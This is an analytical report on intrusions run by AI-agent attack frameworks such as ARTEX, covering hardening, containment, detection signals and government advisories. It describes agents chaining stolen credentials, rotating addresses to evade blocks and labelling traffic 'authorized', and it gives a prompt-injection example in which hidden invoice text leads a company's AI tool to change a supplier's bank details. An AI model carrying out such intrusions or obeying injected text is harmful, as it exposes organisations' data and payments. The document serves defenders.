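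The aim is to keep an ordinary account from becoming a route to privileged access. In *The FBI ARTEX Advisory and the Paths to Your Critical Systems*, Kohler (2026) argues that defenders should map these routes and cut them before an agent finds them. For example, a helpdesk account might be able to reset the password of a maintenance account, which might control a server that an administrator uses. None of these permissions looks especially dangerous alone, but together they lead from the helpdesk to control of the network.

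Large networks can contain thousands of such routes, and many often pass through the same few accounts. If 40 employees' accounts all lead to an administrator account through one maintenance account, removing one permission from the maintenance account cuts all 40 routes.

Kohler's argument is plausible because a program can quickly find a route through a large directory that a person may need days to find. However, his employer, SpecterOps, sells software for finding such routes, and he gives defenders a reason to buy it.

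Another risk is the systems companies use to manage laptops and phones remotely. An administrator can use them to erase every device or install a program on all of them. An intruder who controls such a system has little need for lateral movement, because it is already connected to every machine. Mandiant added advice on the misuse of these systems to its guide on March 13.

### Network boundaries

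Mandiant's guide recommends dividing a network into segments and restricting machines' outbound connections. daily.dev specifically mentions a boundary between office computers and the systems that control physical equipment. Segmentation makes it harder for attackers to move through the network, and restricting outbound connections makes it harder for them to control compromised machines and steal data.

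At the internet provider, blocks on outgoing connections delayed the intruder, who got around them by using a single exempt server as a relay.

Agents are good at looking for exceptions because they can test every server and record each failure. A boundary with one forgotten opening may have been adequate when an intruder had to find the opening by hand. Defenders facing agents need to look for such openings themselves, preferably with a tool that tests as thoroughly as the agents do.

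Limits on outgoing connections can also protect other organisations. In Google's six-hour case, a rule allowing the victim's cloud machines to contact only the services they needed would have made the intruder's scan much harder, at least until the intruder could change the rule.

### Records and coverage

Mandiant urges organisations to close "critical visibility gaps", meaning parts of the network where nobody can see what is happening. *M-Trends* also warns that security software that recognises only known malware is not enough. An intruder who logs in with a valid password and uses the computer's own tools may never install anything that such software would recognise.

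Records let defenders notice an intrusion and find all the machines and accounts involved, though they don't block it. Finding them all matters more when agents work on several at once. If investigators disconnect three compromised servers but miss a fourth, the agents can continue from there.

Gaps in coverage, which VAPOR PANDA's agents searched for, have also become easier to exploit. A network of 5,000 machines with 99% coverage would still have 50 unprotected machines, and a program could list them in minutes.

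### A supplier portal, with and without the measures

A hypothetical firm makes garden machinery and runs a portal, last updated a year ago, where suppliers can look up orders. The portal's settings file contains the password of an account that reads orders from an internal database. To save work, staff gave that account administrator powers on the backup server, with the same password. The times are invented, but the FBI has observed attacks on supplier systems, passwords left in files and the theft of administrators' credentials.

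Without the measures, the agents find the portal in five minutes and identify its old version. By minute 12 they have used a known flaw to read a password from the settings file. The portal's server can connect to every other server in the company, so the agents try the password on each one. The backup server accepts it at minute 20. They get an administrator's password from a backup of the company's directory, and by minute 40 they have privileged access. They start copying customer records at minute 60 and finish at minute 90.

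The login to the backup server sets off an alert at minute 20. An analyst reads it at minute 35 and asks a manager for permission to disconnect the portal. The manager calls the purchasing department, which wants to know how suppliers will see their orders. The analyst gets permission at minute 95, five minutes after the last customer record was stolen.

With the measures in place, the update has removed the known flaw and the agents can't get in by this route. But firms sometimes miss updates. If this one did, the agents can read the settings file, but it no longer contains a permanent password. The portal instead gets a temporary credential that can only read orders from one database. The agents can steal the suppliers' orders, which is a real loss, but they can't log in to the backup server, so the intrusion stops before they gain privileged access.

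Suppose the firm also left the old password in a forgotten copy of the file and never changed the password. The network now lets the portal connect only to the order database, so the attempt to reach the backup server fails. The failed connection sets off an alert at minute 20, and the analyst, who already has permission to disconnect the portal, does so at minute 35. The suppliers' orders may be gone, but the customer records are safe.

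Several measures on the same route are useful because any one of them may fail. Agents, however, can try many routes. Suppose that a route has four measures on it, each of which independently stops half of all attempts. An attempt then gets through with a probability of 1 in 16. If the agents have ten such routes, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (15/16)^10 ≈ 48%

A fifth measure on every route would reduce this to about 27%. Closing five of the ten routes would reduce it to about 28%, and might be much cheaper if the firm no longer needs those routes. This supports Roth's case for removing things. However, the calculation assumes that each measure fails independently, while in a real network one administrator's password may defeat several at once.

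### The case for approving containment in advance

In the example, waiting for permission was the longest part of the response. Roth describes the same problem: "The decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour." A production system is one the business is using.

At the rate Huntress reported, an automated intrusion can run more than 270 commands in an hour. Zorz concludes that such speeds leave no time for a response that relies only on people.

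That is slightly too strong, because the internet provider's defenders contained the intrusion within a few hours. By then the intruder had already reached subscriber records, but nobody knows how much more the intruder would have taken with another day.

The solution is for managers, security staff and the people who run a system to agree beforehand on what would justify disconnecting it, who may do it and who will restore it. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the US agency also wants organisations to authorise such action in advance. *M-Trends* argues more broadly for what Mandiant calls "proactive containment", which means acting before a minor alert becomes a disaster.

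When containment is approved in advance, an analyst can still read the alert and decide whether it meets the agreed conditions. At the garden machinery firm, this would save the hour between minutes 35 and 95. Letting software disconnect the portal automatically would save up to 15 minutes more, but nobody would have checked the alert first.

Slow decisions were a problem before ARTEX. In early July, *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) described hackers who got in and out of networks "faster than ever." According to Mandiant, the median time between a first break-in and the handover of access to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

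Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* explains that the groups who break in had started installing the second group's malware before the handover. This change came from better organisation among criminals and didn't require AI agents. Fast containment would therefore be useful even if ARTEX disappeared, and the 22 seconds should not be used as evidence of how fast agents work.

Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* takes the argument much further, arguing that if an attacker uses agents for 90% of an attack, defenders must use agents for 90% of their own work, including investigating the attack and repairing the damage. The company sells products for this purpose.

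The matching percentages don't follow from the argument. An attacker's agent can make 1,000 mistakes with little consequence and needs to succeed only once, while one mistake by a defender's agent may cut a hospital off from its patient records. Defenders need to be fast at tasks where a delay would help the intruder, and those tasks may be a small part of their work.

### What a false alarm costs

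Automatic isolation can take a working system offline when there is no attack. Even very accurate detection software will do this often if real attacks are rare. Suppose a company's software examines 100,000 logins a day and wrongly treats one in 100,000 as an attack. It will isolate a healthy system about once a day. If the company has one real intrusion a year, and the software catches it, about 365 of the year's 366 isolations will be mistakes.

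Whether this is acceptable depends on the system. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *C* the cost of isolating a healthy system and *L* the loss that isolation would prevent in a real attack. Isolation is the better choice on average when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

In this example, *p* is 1 in 366, or about 0.3%. If disconnecting an employee's laptop costs $100 in lost work and could prevent a loss of $100,000, the company should do it whenever *p* is above 0.1%, so it should act on this alarm despite all the false ones. If disconnecting an online shop's payment system costs $200,000 and could prevent a loss of $1 million, *p* has to be above about 17%, so 0.3% is far too low to justify it.

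A hospital or power company can't base the decision on money alone, because an outage could injure someone. These organizations have the strongest reasons to rely on a person's judgement and to decide in advance what that person may do.

Containment can be disruptive even when the attack is real. ConnectWise's shutdown made some of its services unavailable for about four days, though leaving them on could have been worse.

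The locked accounts in Storm-0940's password campaign are an example of automatic containment, but locking an account may also keep out its real owner. An attacker can trigger this kind of defence on purpose. If a company's software disconnects any server that receives suspicious traffic, an attacker could shut down the company's online shop by sending such traffic to the shop's server, and AI agents produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

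The usual reply is to automate a smaller step. Software can end one login session, suspend one account or block a server's outgoing connections while customers keep using it. In the supplier portal example, blocking the portal's connections to other internal servers would have kept the agents away from the backups while still letting suppliers look up their orders. Such a step is easy to reverse, so the company can act on a less certain alarm. But it may not be enough if the intruder already has another way in.

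Another response is to let AI do most of the checking and leave the final judgement to people. Google's *Protecting customers in record time* describes how Mandiant's monitoring service handled an attack that spread through Axios, a widely used code package. One AI agent quickly judged that a compromise was likely, and a longer investigation by agents traced it to the supply chain. Mandiant's experts then confirmed the findings and checked all the company's other customers for the same problem. The faster investigation the account describes would shorten the 15 minutes that the analyst needed in the example. Google is describing its own product, however, and gives no rate of false alarms.

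A small firm may have nobody on duty to check alarms from Friday evening until Monday. Without automatic responses, such a firm would often take two days to respond to a weekend alarm. It therefore has more reason to automate than a bank with analysts on duty around the clock, though it is probably less able to test the response rules beforehand.

The evidence therefore best supports a mix of advance approval, automatic action and human decisions. Approval in advance takes little effort and saves the hour that Roth describes, so almost any organisation can benefit from it. Automatic action makes most sense for steps that are easy to undo and for machines the business can do without for an hour. If a system's failure could hurt people, it is usually better to have a person on duty with clear authority to act.

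### Observed cases and reasoning

Each of these measures addresses something intruders have done, except approving containment in advance, which is justified mainly by timing. An observed attack shows that a weakness was real, but not that the remedy would have stopped the agents, which might have found another way in.

| Measure | What investigators have observed | What is still reasoning |
|---|---|---|
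| Removing or updating exposed systems | Attacks on neglected portals and old applications (FBI) | How many intruders would give up if these were gone |
| Limiting password guesses | Nearly 98% of responses to Storm-0940's attempts were lockouts (Greig) | Whether a slower attack would have done better |
| Replacing old secrets | Forged administrator access with unreplaced keys (FBI) | Whether the agents had another route |
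| Cutting routes to administrator powers | A survey of more than 110,000 directory entries (FBI) | Whether removing a few permissions stops agents (Kohler) |
| Restricting outgoing connections | A failed connection, followed by a relay, at the internet provider | How much time a stricter rule would gain |
| Security software on every machine | Blocked attempts at lateral movement (FBI) | How often it blocks them |
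| Approving containment in advance | Intrusions that moved faster than an hour-long decision | How much data the saved time would protect |

The rows on password guesses and security software are the strongest because in both, an existing defence stopped agents or software during a real attack. Neither row includes a general success rate. Most of Storm-0940's attempts to break into organisations failed, but Greig, reporting Microsoft's findings, doesn't say which defences caused most of those failures.

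The published accounts of these intrusions don't show how much each defensive measure reduces an agent's chance of success. Controlled tests come closer to showing this. In Booz Allen's test, GLM 5.2 needed a stolen password, which is good evidence for protecting passwords, at least against that model on that network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI agents as defenders rather than individual hardening measures.

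GPT-6.2 Astra's success at Zero Energy suggests that relying on hardening alone is risky. But nobody was responding to alerts, so the test can't show what fast containment would have added.

Researchers could test this by running the same agent against copies of one network, each missing a different security measure. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 20 runs on each of eight copies would cost about $27,000. Building the network would take much more time and money than running the model, but it would let a company find out which measure to pay for first.

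## Recognising an intrusion run by agents

To detect an intrusion, defenders can look for a particular tool, using indicators of compromise such as the addresses, file names and labels that investigators recorded in earlier attacks. They can also look for behaviour, such as a burst of requests or an intruder using a password seconds after finding it. An indicator can identify a tool by name, but it may match only some copies, and only for a short time. Many hacking tools behave in these ways, but so does a lot of harmless software.

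### Why the victim has no copy of ARTEX

Security software on individual machines often looks for malicious files. ARTEX runs on the operator's server, so, as The Hacker News points out, there is no ARTEX program to find on a victim's machine. The agents send requests over the internet, and the victim's systems answer them much as they would answer a customer's browser. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems hosting the framework, but these are the machines operators attack from, not the victims' machines.

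Intruders may still leave other programs behind, such as web shells and remote-control tools, which security software can detect. Vehent (2026) reports in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the South Korean attacks left few such programs. Seven financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. Entry points included a service for checking loan progress and a mobile system for employees. The attackers sent valid queries but substituted other identifiers, and the services returned the matching records without checking who was asking.

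One exception is Google's six-hour case, in which the intruder assembled a framework inside the victim's cloud, where investigators could look for its files. The same could happen to any organisation whose servers an intruder uses to attack others.

ReversingLabs analysed 184 ARTEX builds from 11 forks. Because these are the builds that operators run, a hosting company could use their file signatures to check its customers' servers, but a typical victim would find nothing on its own machines. ReversingLabs' findings about how the agents act are more useful to victims.

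### Labels and addresses

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), the notice of December 5, includes both kinds of evidence. One ARTEX fingerprint is the word "artex", which may appear in file names or in a user agent, the label a program uses to identify itself to a website. The FBI also found user agents containing copied domain names and reassuring words such as "authorized" and "security-scan".

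The FBI warns that intruders may falsify these labels. A model may also add them because it has been told that it is running a penetration test, and testers often label their traffic so that the client can recognise it. In either case, the word "authorized" in a log is not evidence of permission.

Huntress lists two more unusual traces, "zz" strings and leaked intent IDs. If ARTEX uses "intent" as Cairn does, an intent ID is the framework's reference for a planned step. A person typing commands has no reason to number each planned step, so a leaked intent ID is good evidence that a framework was used. It doesn't show whether the operator is a criminal or a hired tester.

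Software can misidentify itself, so defenders who sort visits by label can mistake other bots for AI agents and miss real agents. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that at one online marketplace, software trying out stolen passwords posed as an AI agent in 414,210 visits, while a real agent posed as an ordinary desktop browser.

IP addresses are useful to defenders for a shorter time when agents run the intrusion. According to The Hacker News, ReversingLabs found that agents changed their user-agent string with each burst of password guesses and replaced blocked addresses within minutes. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to identify and block an address, and the agents need three to replace it. The attack then runs for 30 minutes out of every 33, so blocking stops it about 9% of the time.

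Blocking an old address can also cut off a harmless service. The FBI lists about 100 addresses but advises organisations to investigate them before blocking any, because hosting companies may since have reassigned them. It also found scripts for guessing passwords through proxies, which pass on traffic for others, so an address in a victim's log may belong to an intermediary who knows nothing about the attack.

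### Why old indicators are worth keeping

Reassignment matters much less in a search of old logs. If an intruder used an address in October, a login from it in October is suspicious no matter who has the address now. The FBI recommends treating its list as infrastructure that investigators observed during a particular period, and checking any match against other evidence.

A program can compare 100 addresses with a year of logins in very little time, and a match gives investigators a place to start. Suppose a company finds one successful login from a listed address on October 14. It can then trace how far the intrusion went by checking what that account did over the next hour, which other machines it reached and whether it created new credentials.

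Finding no match with published indicators is much weaker evidence than finding one. If the intruders used a new address, an organisation will find no match, but they may still be in its network. The first victims of any campaign have no published indicators to check, and Cisco Talos warns that the frameworks leave defenders less time to detect such a compromise.

A machine's name can remain useful as an indicator for longer than its address. In Huntress' *Know Thy Enemy*, an account of an older intrusion, investigators traced a remote-control tool to a machine whose name did not fit the victim's naming system. Huntress has found that intruders rarely change their machines' names, so a login from a machine with a known bad name is a reliable warning. That finding concerns people who reuse their own computers, and it may hold less well for an operator who rents a new server every week.

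A noisy attack can also leave gaps in old logs. Thousands of failed logins can fill a default-size Windows security log, and new entries then overwrite the old ones. Huntress' *I Wish I Was a Little Bit Taller* recommends searching for any remaining addresses, machine names and times on other machines, where the records may be intact.

### What the forks have in common

The FBI lists three general signs of agents: faster decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and use of newly discovered credentials. The Hacker News adds login attempts at exact one-second intervals and an application that grants itself new credentials.

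Forks are likely to share much of this behaviour because it comes from how the software works. For example, the shared graph lets one agent immediately use a password that another has found, and renaming a fork or translating its menus does not change the graph.

Other frameworks behave similarly. Decipher reports that during the CyberStrikeAI attack on the internet provider, the intruder's probe of a database service failed, and the intruder then tried again with one setting changed from 26 bytes to 28. Defenders could not have listed that exact change as an indicator in advance, but they could look for a failed request that is repeated almost immediately with a small change.

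The FBI also tries to distinguish ARTEX from other agents by behaviour. Its list includes bursts of traffic, account names created within seconds, and related names with consecutive numbers. But it acknowledges that rapid queries to several interfaces may come from other frameworks too. The behavioural signs are therefore better for identifying the whole class of agents than for identifying ARTEX itself. This mostly helps defenders, since an organisation attacked with Cairn needs much the same response as one attacked with ARTEX.

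A single behaviour may look entirely normal. Vehent names four weak signals from the South Korean attacks, where the requests came from dozens of addresses in several countries:

- one session opened an unusual number of different records;
- the record numbers changed systematically from one request to the next;
- the service returned sensitive details in bulk;
- identical queries arrived from changing addresses at the same time.

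Vehent argues that only the combination of all four signals reveals the breach. Requiring all four could reduce false alarms. In an invented example, a bank sorts a day's traffic into a million groups of related requests, and each signal appears in 1% of the harmless groups. An alarm based on one signal would go off falsely 10,000 times a day. If the signals were independent, all four would appear together by chance in one harmless group out of 100 million, or one false alarm every 100 days.

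Real signals are seldom independent. An employee auditing old loans may open hundreds of records in numerical order and receive sensitive details for each, which produces three of the four signals. If 500 harmless groups a day look like this, and 1% of them also involve changing addresses, the bank gets five false alarms a day. An analyst can handle five, but the estimate of one in 100 days would have been far too low. The bank would have to measure its own traffic to know which figure is closer.

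### Agent, script or person

Evenly spaced attempts are good evidence that an intrusion is automated, but poor evidence that an AI is running it. Attempts exactly one second apart suggest a timer in a program. If a model chose each attempt separately, the gaps should vary, because a model takes longer over some replies than others. However, an agent can start a script for repetitive work such as guessing passwords, and the log then shows the script's even timing.

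Changes of tactic between the bursts are a stronger sign of agents than the bursts themselves. At the East Asian university, Cairn's agents gave up on a database server and started guessing real users' passwords. A fixed script could have made that switch only if a programmer had planned for it.

Human intruders also make repeated attempts with small corrections, so only the speed and number of those attempts suggest an agent. Huntress' *Trial, Error, and Typos* criticises reports that present human attacks as smooth and well planned. In the records it examines, intruders often experiment and respond to failure. Typing mistakes suggest a person, since models seldom misspell commands.

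Some agents can browse websites enough like a person to get past tools that sort visitors into humans and bots, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*. A person who pastes each error message into a chatbot and runs the answer would also be hard to classify, because a model writes the corrections but they arrive at human speed.

An intruder's behaviour rarely proves that an agent is at work. Defenders don't need proof for their first response, because a stolen password needs cancelling whether a script or an agent is using it. The distinction matters more afterwards, because a simple script that has lost its password will probably fail until somebody changes the script, while an agent may already be trying another route. Defenders who suspect an agent should therefore check other accounts and servers sooner.

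### Tests and ordinary automation

An authorised test with ARTEX should produce the same bursts, retries and labels as an attack. A tester can make the two easier to distinguish by telling the security team in advance which addresses the test will come from, which systems it covers and when it will run. The team can then call the tester about anything suspicious. Activity outside the agreed systems still needs a response, as the accidental break-in at WorkOS showed.

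Programmers' own AI assistants are a more common source of confusion. They read files, run commands, correct errors and use credentials at high speed. Alerts from such agents grew by 685%, according to Intezer figures cited in Capstone Technologies Group's *Enterprise AI Adoption Reshapes SOC Detection for Claude, Codex and Cursor*. Intezer classed 94.1% of the alerts as noise.

A security team that silences all alerts from coding assistants could miss a real attack, since the intruder in Google's six-hour case used a coding chatbot. It would be safer to silence alerts only for particular harmless tasks, such as an assistant testing code in its own project folder, and keep the alert for an assistant that reads another team's passwords.

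| Sign | A harmless explanation | What a defender could check |
|---|---|---|
| "artex" or "authorized" in a label (FBI) | An authorised test | Whether the named tester confirms it |
| Logins exactly one second apart (The Hacker News) | A scheduled program with an expired password | Whether it tries one account or many |
| Quick changes to a failed request (FBI) | A coding assistant repairing its own program | Whether the target belongs to that project |
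| Immediate use of a new credential (FBI) | Software that installs other software | Whether a planned update was under way |
| Accounts created within seconds (FBI) | A system that sets up accounts for new staff | Whether the names match real employees |
| An application grants itself new credentials (The Hacker News) | Routine replacement of old keys | Whether the owner had scheduled it |

### Whether the noise helps

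Google's incident responders say these frameworks trade stealth for speed. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* repeats some of their examples. In one intrusion, an ARTEX agent generated 240 log events while trying to take control of the server through a database. In another, an agent used an application's notification feature to email over 1,300 employees.

The emails were noisy, since any of the recipients could have reported them. The 240 log events would be harder to spot, which illustrates Tracebit's point that "loud is different from caught." On a server that records 50,000 events an hour, they would make up about 0.5% of the hour's entries, and an analyst would have to pick them out while the agent carried on.

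The claim describes a tendency, and the evidence for it is somewhat one-sided because investigators are more likely to find noisy intrusions than quiet ones. VAPOR PANDA's preference for machines without security software would have reduced alerts without slowing the agents much, so an operator can gain some stealth and keep most of the speed.

Even an early alarm may leave little time to respond. Tracebit, citing Google, reports that one intruder went from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and that in one case it took 15 minutes. An alert that waits half an hour in a queue would be too late for the 15-minute intrusion, though still useful against the four-hour one.

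Defenders can get an earlier and clearer alarm by planting decoys, or canaries, which are files, accounts and keys that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. An agent that searches widely has more chances to find one. Tracebit, which sells decoys, gave agents limited access to an imitation company account in Amazon's cloud. The agents used AntiFox, a fork of ARTEX, with six models, and touched a decoy in all 59 runs. The median time to the first touch was under five minutes with five of the models and 12 minutes 36 seconds with the sixth, GPT-6 Astra.

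The decoys also contained misleading text. One was a fake penetration-test report that described vulnerable systems as traps. The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without decoys and in 11 of 59 runs with nine decoys. This drop came from deception, not from anyone responding to the alerts, so it doesn't measure how well a security team would have used the warning. A real company's account would also contain far more genuine files, so an agent might take longer to find a decoy there.

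In a separate run with the same traps but a different fork, agents using GLM-5.3 touched the first decoy after 5 minutes 24 seconds and reached their first objective after 54 minutes 18 seconds. A defender would have had almost 49 minutes to disable the compromised account, which is plenty of time, but only if somebody is on duty and has permission to act.

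## What governments concluded and whether the threat is new

In the six weeks to December 5, cyber agencies in Canada, the United States and Britain published warnings about agentic offensive frameworks. They agree that attackers who use the frameworks work faster and reach more targets, and that ordinary security measures still stop most attacks. Each government has seen such attacks itself, but the agencies rely mostly on companies for details such as how fast an intrusion ran.

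### What each agency saw for itself

Canada published first, with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) in late October. Its main case, a campaign by the Chinese group Storm-0940, came from Microsoft. By November 21 the agency had more observations of its own, and it reported in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations in several sectors for months. It has not attributed this activity to anyone, and it cautions that being targeted doesn't necessarily mean an organisation has been breached. It also refers to a September warning about attackers who used AI to find and attack industrial control systems, which run machinery in places such as waterworks.

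The agency also analysed the AI hacking tool infrastructure it had observed worldwide. ARTEX accounted for about 46%, CyberStrikeAI for 28% and PentAGI for 14%. These are shares of infrastructure, so they don't show which tool causes the most break-ins.

Ten days later, The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026) reported unauthorised activity on the Canadian government's networks. The hackers appeared to be using AI tools, though the report did not name a framework.

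Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) wrote *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Their paper names ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI, as well as three frameworks that are not on CISA's list: RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold that agents or people could use later.

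CISA's "numerous incidents" are the broadest American evidence and the hardest to interpret. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. "Numerous" could mean 20 incidents or 500, and an incident may be a failed attempt. Greig also lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, among others, but CISA's alert doesn't connect its incidents to any of them.

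The FBI's alert of November 13 is the most detailed of these documents, but companies supplied most of its case detail. The bureau's December 5 notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), draws on FBI investigations and on reports made to the bureau. It describes scripts on the attackers' infrastructure for probing login systems and testing stolen passwords, but names no victims.

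"Super intelligence" in the American documents is US agencies' current term for AI, as Constantin (2026) explains in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The FBI even applies the term to the tools companies use to read emails and invoices.

### One measurement in several documents

The FBI almost certainly took its figure of under three hours to privileged access from Microsoft. The same figure appears in the Canadian bulletin, which attributes it to the Storm-0940 attacks. But Greig wrote that Canadian officials had "dealt with" such incidents, which makes Microsoft's finding sound like a separate Canadian one.

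Repeating a finding doesn't make it more reliable. Suppose each of three investigators has a 20% chance of getting a figure wrong. If they work independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If two of them copy the third, the chance is still 20%.

Copying can also introduce errors. The FBI's alert originally said that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers' tenants, which went further than Microsoft's account. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint published six days later, refers to "attempted sign-ins" in the same sentence. The FBI had probably corrected the text in the meantime. The original wording seems to have been a mistake, so it is not reliable confirmation of 2,250 breaches.

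The alert's count of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles comes from Censys, as Greig notes. The Canadian agency also contributed to CISA's alert, which recommends documents from the FBI, Britain, Canada, Google and Microsoft. Such cooperation can improve the advice, but it means the documents are not independent evidence.

Each agency confirms from its own incidents or observations that attackers use these frameworks against real organisations. The agencies provide much less independent support for any particular speed, victim count or success rate.

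### Where the advice differs

Most of the official advice matches Google's: expose less to the internet, install updates quickly, require logins that resist phishing, limit what each account can do and divide the network. CISA also advises organisations to send their logs to a separate, protected system, where an intruder who controls a server can't easily alter them, and to have staff practise preserving evidence. The Canadian agency recommends rehearsing for incidents that unfold within hours rather than days.

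The agencies differ on who should start containment. CISA asks organisations to name people who may carry out steps that managers have already approved and tested. The FBI wants software to take basic steps, such as cancelling a stolen password or isolating a machine, and staff to review them afterwards. The FBI's approach suits steps that are easy to undo, while CISA's is better for systems where responding to a false alarm would be very disruptive.

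The FBI also recommends replacing permanent passwords for programs with tokens that expire quickly and permit only one task. A token that an agent finds in an old file will probably have expired. An intruder who controls the program that requests the tokens could still get new ones.

The FBI also recommends that a person approve any payment, change of records or change of settings by a company's own AI tools if they read outside material. An attacker might send a supplier's invoice with hidden text telling the tool that reads it to change the supplier's bank details. If the tool can edit payment records, it may make the change, and the company's next payment to that supplier would go to the attacker. This attack doesn't require ARTEX, so a company that is well protected against ARTEX could still be vulnerable.

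Like Kohler, the FBI advises companies to start with the weaknesses that lead to critical systems. A general severity ranking might put each of these weaknesses near the bottom.

### New speed, old weaknesses

Google describes "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions", while CISA writes that the frameworks change neither attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target. These statements are compatible, since Google's is mainly about speed, and CISA agrees that speed and scale have increased. Google and CISA disagree about whether a large enough increase in speed should be called a new kind of threat.

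There is good evidence that AI makes attacks faster, but the size of the speedup is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, cites an intrusion that Unit 42 investigated, in which the attackers took under ten hours to do work that would have taken people an estimated two weeks. That is at least eight times as fast if two weeks means 80 working hours, and more than 33 times as fast if it means working around the clock. Both ratios depend on the two-week estimate, because nobody timed people carrying out the same intrusion.

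The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security goes further, writing that reconnaissance and exploitation that once took days or weeks can now take minutes. It cites its own earlier guidance on ransomware for this claim, which is true of some steps but misleading about a whole attack, since Cairn's agents spent about 22 hours on failed routes at one university.

There is also good evidence that attackers reach more targets, since VAPOR PANDA targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. It is harder to say how much successful attacks have increased. On September 22, Martin (2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record pace of software fixes. On November 3, Martin (2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*) still reported no corresponding rise in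 exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated its "marked rise" back to September. Victims often discover and report intrusions late, which may explain the discrepancy between these accounts. Alternatively, organisations may have begun to recognise attacks as AI-assisted only after the publicity about ARTEX.

Greig reports that incident response firms told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than in the same month a year earlier. The increase is large, but far smaller than the growth in ARTEX consoles. Many of the new consoles may belong to testers or to attackers who fail. The firms' figures may also be too low, because some firms were turning victims away.

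CISA's statement that the techniques are unchanged holds for most of the investigated attacks. The NCSC likewise found that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit were new, and judged that best practice would have prevented nearly everything. The flaw that Cairn's agents used at the East Asian university is a partial exception, because it was unreported but of a familiar type.

The frameworks can also combine old techniques in unusual ways. Criminals were stealing keys long before ARTEX, but in a campaign that Amazon investigated, attackers used ARTEX to steal keys to AI models, then used those keys to pay for the models that searched for more, according to Greig. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security similarly says the new element is attackers' ability to link known techniques, automate them and repeat them against many targets.

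On December 1, a week after its post about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (Haigh, 2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), this second post responded to the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, which helps explain the change of tone. The first post described what attackers were doing in November, while the second covered what the most capable models could do. More attackers may later gain access to those capabilities, so CISA's statement could go out of date fairly soon.

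An increase in attacks through known weaknesses was also predictable. The NCSC forecast in an earlier assessment that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest updates. "Paradigm" is a reasonable word for a change in how quickly defenders have to act, but it is less suitable if it leads them to neglect updates and passwords while they look for a defence designed for AI.

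### How much the agents do alone

The FBI calls ARTEX an example of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". Constantin writes that the tools automate every step, but the FBI refers to "multiple phases". The Canadian agency says attacks are not yet fully autonomous, because people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation.

The Canadian description fits the evidence best. VAPOR PANDA's operator gave instructions throughout a campaign, while some Cairn operations began with a domain name and one line of text. The amount of human involvement may depend on how easily software can check its own results. An agent can test whether a stolen key works in a second, so a person has little to add. Deciding which of a foreign ministry's emails matter to a government is much harder to automate.

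### Can beginners run complex intrusions?

The FBI wrote on November 13 that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" carry out complex operations against several targets at once. If this is right, many people outside the groups that investigators already follow could become capable of a serious attack.

The alert gives two citations for the claim but no example of a beginner who has done it. The campaigns it singles out involve people with more than minimal skill. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021. The operator behind the South Korean attacks used several models, including one to check another's output for gaps, which suggests some experience with AI agents at least.

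The Canadian agency gives only indirect support. Its assessment that AI is "almost certainly" lowering the barriers to cyberattacks predates ARTEX, and its November advisory says the tools "could" further reduce the expertise needed.

Stronger evidence comes from a different campaign, in which the attacker built tools with commercial AI services instead of using a ready-made framework. Amazon judged that this attacker had "limited technical capabilities", according to The CyberWire. The AI services wrote detailed attack plans and produced programs for scanning, extracting passwords and connecting to VPNs. Amazon attributed the tools to one person or a very small group, though it would normally expect so many custom tools to come from a well-funded development team.

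Arete, an incident response company apparently discussing the same campaign, concluded that AI improves efficiency but does not replace technical skill. Both assessments may be right. AI can write a program that the attacker could not, but someone who asks for a program to collect VPN passwords already knows why those passwords are useful. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, likewise wrote about AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

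The short instructions in the Cairn operations don't show whether the attackers were experts or beginners, because an expert who knows that a framework needs little guidance may type as little as a beginner who has none to give. The attackers also chose their targets, changed models when one failed and, in at least one case, supplied passwords.

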